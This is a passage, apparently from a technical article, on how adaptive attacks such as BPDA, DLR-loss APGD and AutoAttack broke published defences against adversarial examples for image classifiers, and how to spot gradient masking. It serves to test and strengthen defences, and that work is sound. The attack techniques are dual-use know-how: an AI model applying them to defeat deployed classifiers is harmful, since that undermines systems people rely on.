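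Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence performs a very long calculation before it classifies the image. PixelDefend, for instance, uses a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images look like, to adjust the input pixel by pixel towards a more probable image. Differentiating through these adjustments is like differentiating through an extremely deep network, in which the gradient shrinks or grows at every layer. PixelDefend's developers reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An attack using BPDA, which skips the long calculation when computing the gradient, reduced this to 9%.

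Athalye and colleagues fully circumvented six of the seven defences. The exception, Defense-GAN, replaces each digit with the closest image a generative model can produce. The researchers found adversarial examples among the model's own images. A perfect version of the defence would leave these unchanged, but the real one finds the closest image only approximately, and its errors disrupted many of the examples. A second attack succeeded on 45% of the images.

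### Thirteen defences after better testing

By 2020, almost all new defences had been tested against some adaptive attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined whether these attacks were good enough. The team chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but published the results for every defence they chose. All thirteen were substantially weaker than originally reported.

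These are the robust accuracies for seven of them on CIFAR-10, at an L∞ budget of about 0.031, or 0.01 for the diverse ensemble:

| Defence | Earlier attack (%) | New attack (%) | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 50.0 | 0.16 | Averaged gradients over many nearby images |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 24 | under 0.5 | Used the distance to each class's centre as the loss |
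| Error-correcting codes | 57 | under 5 | Removed an unstable calculation |
| Diverse ensemble | 48.4 | 0 | Took more and larger steps |
| Mixup inference | about 57 | 43.9 | Included the defence in every step |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 50 | 32 | Averaged over the defence's randomness |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30 | 11 | Attacked each wrong class with a better loss |

The Max-Mahalanobis defence trains a network to place each class's images near a chosen centre. As with distillation, the logits were far apart, with the largest close to 0 and the others near −200. Tramèr and colleagues divided the logits by a constant, as Carlini and Wagner had done against distillation in 2016, but this only reduced accuracy from 24% to 18%. The attack became fully effective when they directly minimised the distance to each wrong class's centre, which is the quantity the network uses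 to choose a label.

The error-correcting defence had a numerical fault much like distillation's. Its code mapped the scores of several networks into the range from 0 to 1, took logarithms, applied a softmax, and took logarithms again to compute the loss. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps and used the logit loss from the Carlini-Wagner attacks, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting every wrong class from five starting points reduced it to below 5%.

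The original attacks on the diverse ensemble used ten steps that were too small; the defence did not mask its gradients. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 cut it to 20%, 250 steps cut it to 10%, and three repetitions cut it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and follows the decision boundary towards the original image, cut it to 0%.

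### AutoAttack and a loss that ignores scale

Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run on a new defence without choosing settings. One obstacle was the scale of the logits, which can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. The logit loss in the Carlini-Wagner attacks does not vanish in this way, but its size still grows with the logits, so an extreme scale could in principle cause trouble. They divided it by another difference between logits to get the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

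DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here y is the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The attack is designed to raise this loss, which is positive only when the model misclassifies the input.

If the logits are 10, 5 and 0 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −(10 − 5)/(10 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100, roughly as distillation at a high temperature does, leaves the loss at −500/1,000 = −0.5 and does not change its gradient with respect to the pixels. The cross-entropy loss would round to zero after the same scaling.

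The CIFAR-10 model whose logits Croce and Hein had divided by hand shows the effect. It was 81.30% accurate without any attack. An attack with cross-entropy only reduced its accuracy to 79.67%. An untargeted attack with the DLR loss reduced it to 44.50%, without anyone having to notice the large logits or choose a divisor.

Across 43 models, the average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 48.53% with DLR. The last two averages are close, but on individual models the Carlini-Wagner loss left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

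AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

- APGD with cross-entropy.
- APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, run on nine wrong classes.
- A targeted form of FAB.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the model's scores but no gradients.

APGD starts with a step size of twice the budget and halves the step size when progress slows, for example when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss. It then restarts from the best image found so far. The only setting left to choose is the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

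Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, using the original models where they could get them. For 49 models without randomness, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the papers had reported in every case but one, where the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. On one MNIST model, robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to 0%. They also tested nine models with random components, and all nine did worse than reported.

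AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench covered more than 120 models and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest accuracy found with any attack. The second figure matters because a standard attack can miss adversarial examples.

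The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the network's outputs jump. AutoAttack left one such adversarially trained model with a robust accuracy of 18.50%, while the tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues left 0.16% at nearly the same perturbation budget. The two tests may not have used exactly the same network, but the gap supports the view of Tramèr and colleagues that no automatic test can replace an attack built for the defence. Croce and Hein themselves present AutoAttack as a minimum requirement.

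### Warning signs, applied to distillation

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack has failed because of bad gradients. Distillation would have produced some but not all of them.

A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, because an iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it. If it does, the iterative search has probably become stuck. This comparison does not reveal the problem with defensive distillation, because FGSM and its iterative version fail equally when the gradient is exactly zero.

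Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks either. Distillation clearly fails this test, since FGSM worked when the examples were made on a substitute model but not when they were made directly on the distilled network. If Papernot and colleagues had tested a transfer attack in 2015, they might have exposed the problem a year earlier.

An attack should succeed on every image if there is no limit on how much it can change the image. When Wiyatno and Xu ran JSMA on the softmax probabilities of distilled networks, it fell far short of this. The original tests did limit the change, so a reader could not tell whether the attack was stuck or needed to change the image more.

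Raising the perturbation budget should raise an attack's success rate, but FGSM's would stay flat on images with no gradient. Papernot and McDaniel gave the result for ε = 0.3. Results at several larger budgets would probably have revealed the fault.

Finally, random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. A success would prove that the gradient attack had missed something. But this test would probably have revealed little about defensive distillation, because random sampling is so inefficient that it normally finds nothing even on an undefended network.

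### What the warning signs miss

Passing these tests does not prove that an attack works. Athalye and colleagues say that the signs may not cover every case of masking, and a partly masked model may show no clear sign.

One of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested passes the check that a white-box attack should be stronger than a black-box one. Square Attack, which is black-box, left a robust accuracy of 64.22%, while white-box APGD with cross-entropy left 59.09%, close to the 58.6% in the original paper. But APGD with the untargeted DLR loss left only 40.33%, and the full AutoAttack left 29.35%. AutoAttack therefore succeeded on about half of the images that the model still classified correctly after the cross-entropy attack, and Square Attack was too weak to reveal this.

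The outcome therefore depends on which black-box attack the evaluator uses. The designers of k-winners-take-all deliberately destroyed the gradients and then checked their defence with transferred examples. Tramèr and colleagues point out that transferred examples typically succeed less than half of the time, so such examples usually cannot disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. Attacks that query the defended model itself are a better check.

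People can also misread signs of masking. The paper on the error-correcting defence presented the fall in its accuracy curve at large budgets as evidence against masking. But accuracy was still nearly 40% at an L∞ budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey. Any classifier would average only 10% accuracy on identical grey images from ten equally common classes, so the attack must have been failing.

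Other attacks fail because of how they are implemented, not because of the model's gradients. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that an attack on one detector succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy loss and 32% with the logit loss, an unusually large gap. The attack code used the raw gradient without the sign operation that L∞ attacks normally apply. The cross-entropy gradient can vary in size from about 1 to below 0.00001, so the attack barely changed images that the model classified confidently.

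An attack's loss can also be easy to optimise without matching the attack's goal. The asymmetrical defence uses one detector per class and rejects an image unless the detector for its predicted class accepts it. Its designers tested it with an attack that first fooled the classifier, then tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. The detector with that score might not be the one for the predicted class, so the attack could keep increasing its loss while the defence still rejected the image. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time and raised only that class's detector score.

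They had expected this defence to survive because its evaluation showed few faults and its networks had no obvious source of masking. Another detector had shown no clear warning sign, partly because its paper reported little beyond detection rates. The paper reported that the detector caught 71.4% of adversarial examples, and the final attack reduced this to 0%. To find such failures, an evaluator has to work out the conditions an image must meet to get past each part of the defence, then check that the attack's loss measures exactly those conditions.

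### Defences that have held up

Adversarial training has survived these re-evaluations best. It chooses the network's parameters θ to solve

minimise over θ: E[ max over allowed δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches for the most damaging change within the budget, and the outer part trains the network to label the changed image correctly. PGD approximates the inner search at every training step. The defence does not rely on hiding gradients, and its designers tested for all five warning signs.

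Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for adversarial training and measured 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031. AutoAttack later lowered the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained model from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Many other defences needed much larger corrections, but this model still misclassifies more than half of the images under attack, compared with about 13% of unmodified images. The best CIFAR-10 model in that comparison, which was trained on additional data, reached 59.53% robust accuracy.

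Adding another defence to adversarial training can reduce robustness, as thermometer encoding did. ME-Net, which randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs them, had a robust accuracy of 32% when adversarially trained, while the same network with adversarial training alone had more than 40%. The extra defence probably weakens the attack used in training, so the network learns to resist only the weak adversarial examples that this attack finds.

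Certified defences come with a proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance of an image, so no later attack can break the guarantee. Randomised smoothing, a common method, labels many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. The size of the majority determines the guaranteed distance.

Neither approach is a general solution. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break newly proposed defences. It reports that adversarial training still resists attack in tests but scales poorly to large models, does not protect against other kinds of change and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Randomised smoothing needs a great deal of computation, and the changes it can guarantee protection against are typically smaller than ones people cannot see.

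For small images, however, the accuracy measured under attack can be close to a proven lower bound. The strongest MNIST model that Croce and Hein tested had been trained to make such a bound easier to prove. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, the model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, and its designers had proved that its true robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. Future attacks can therefore lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points.
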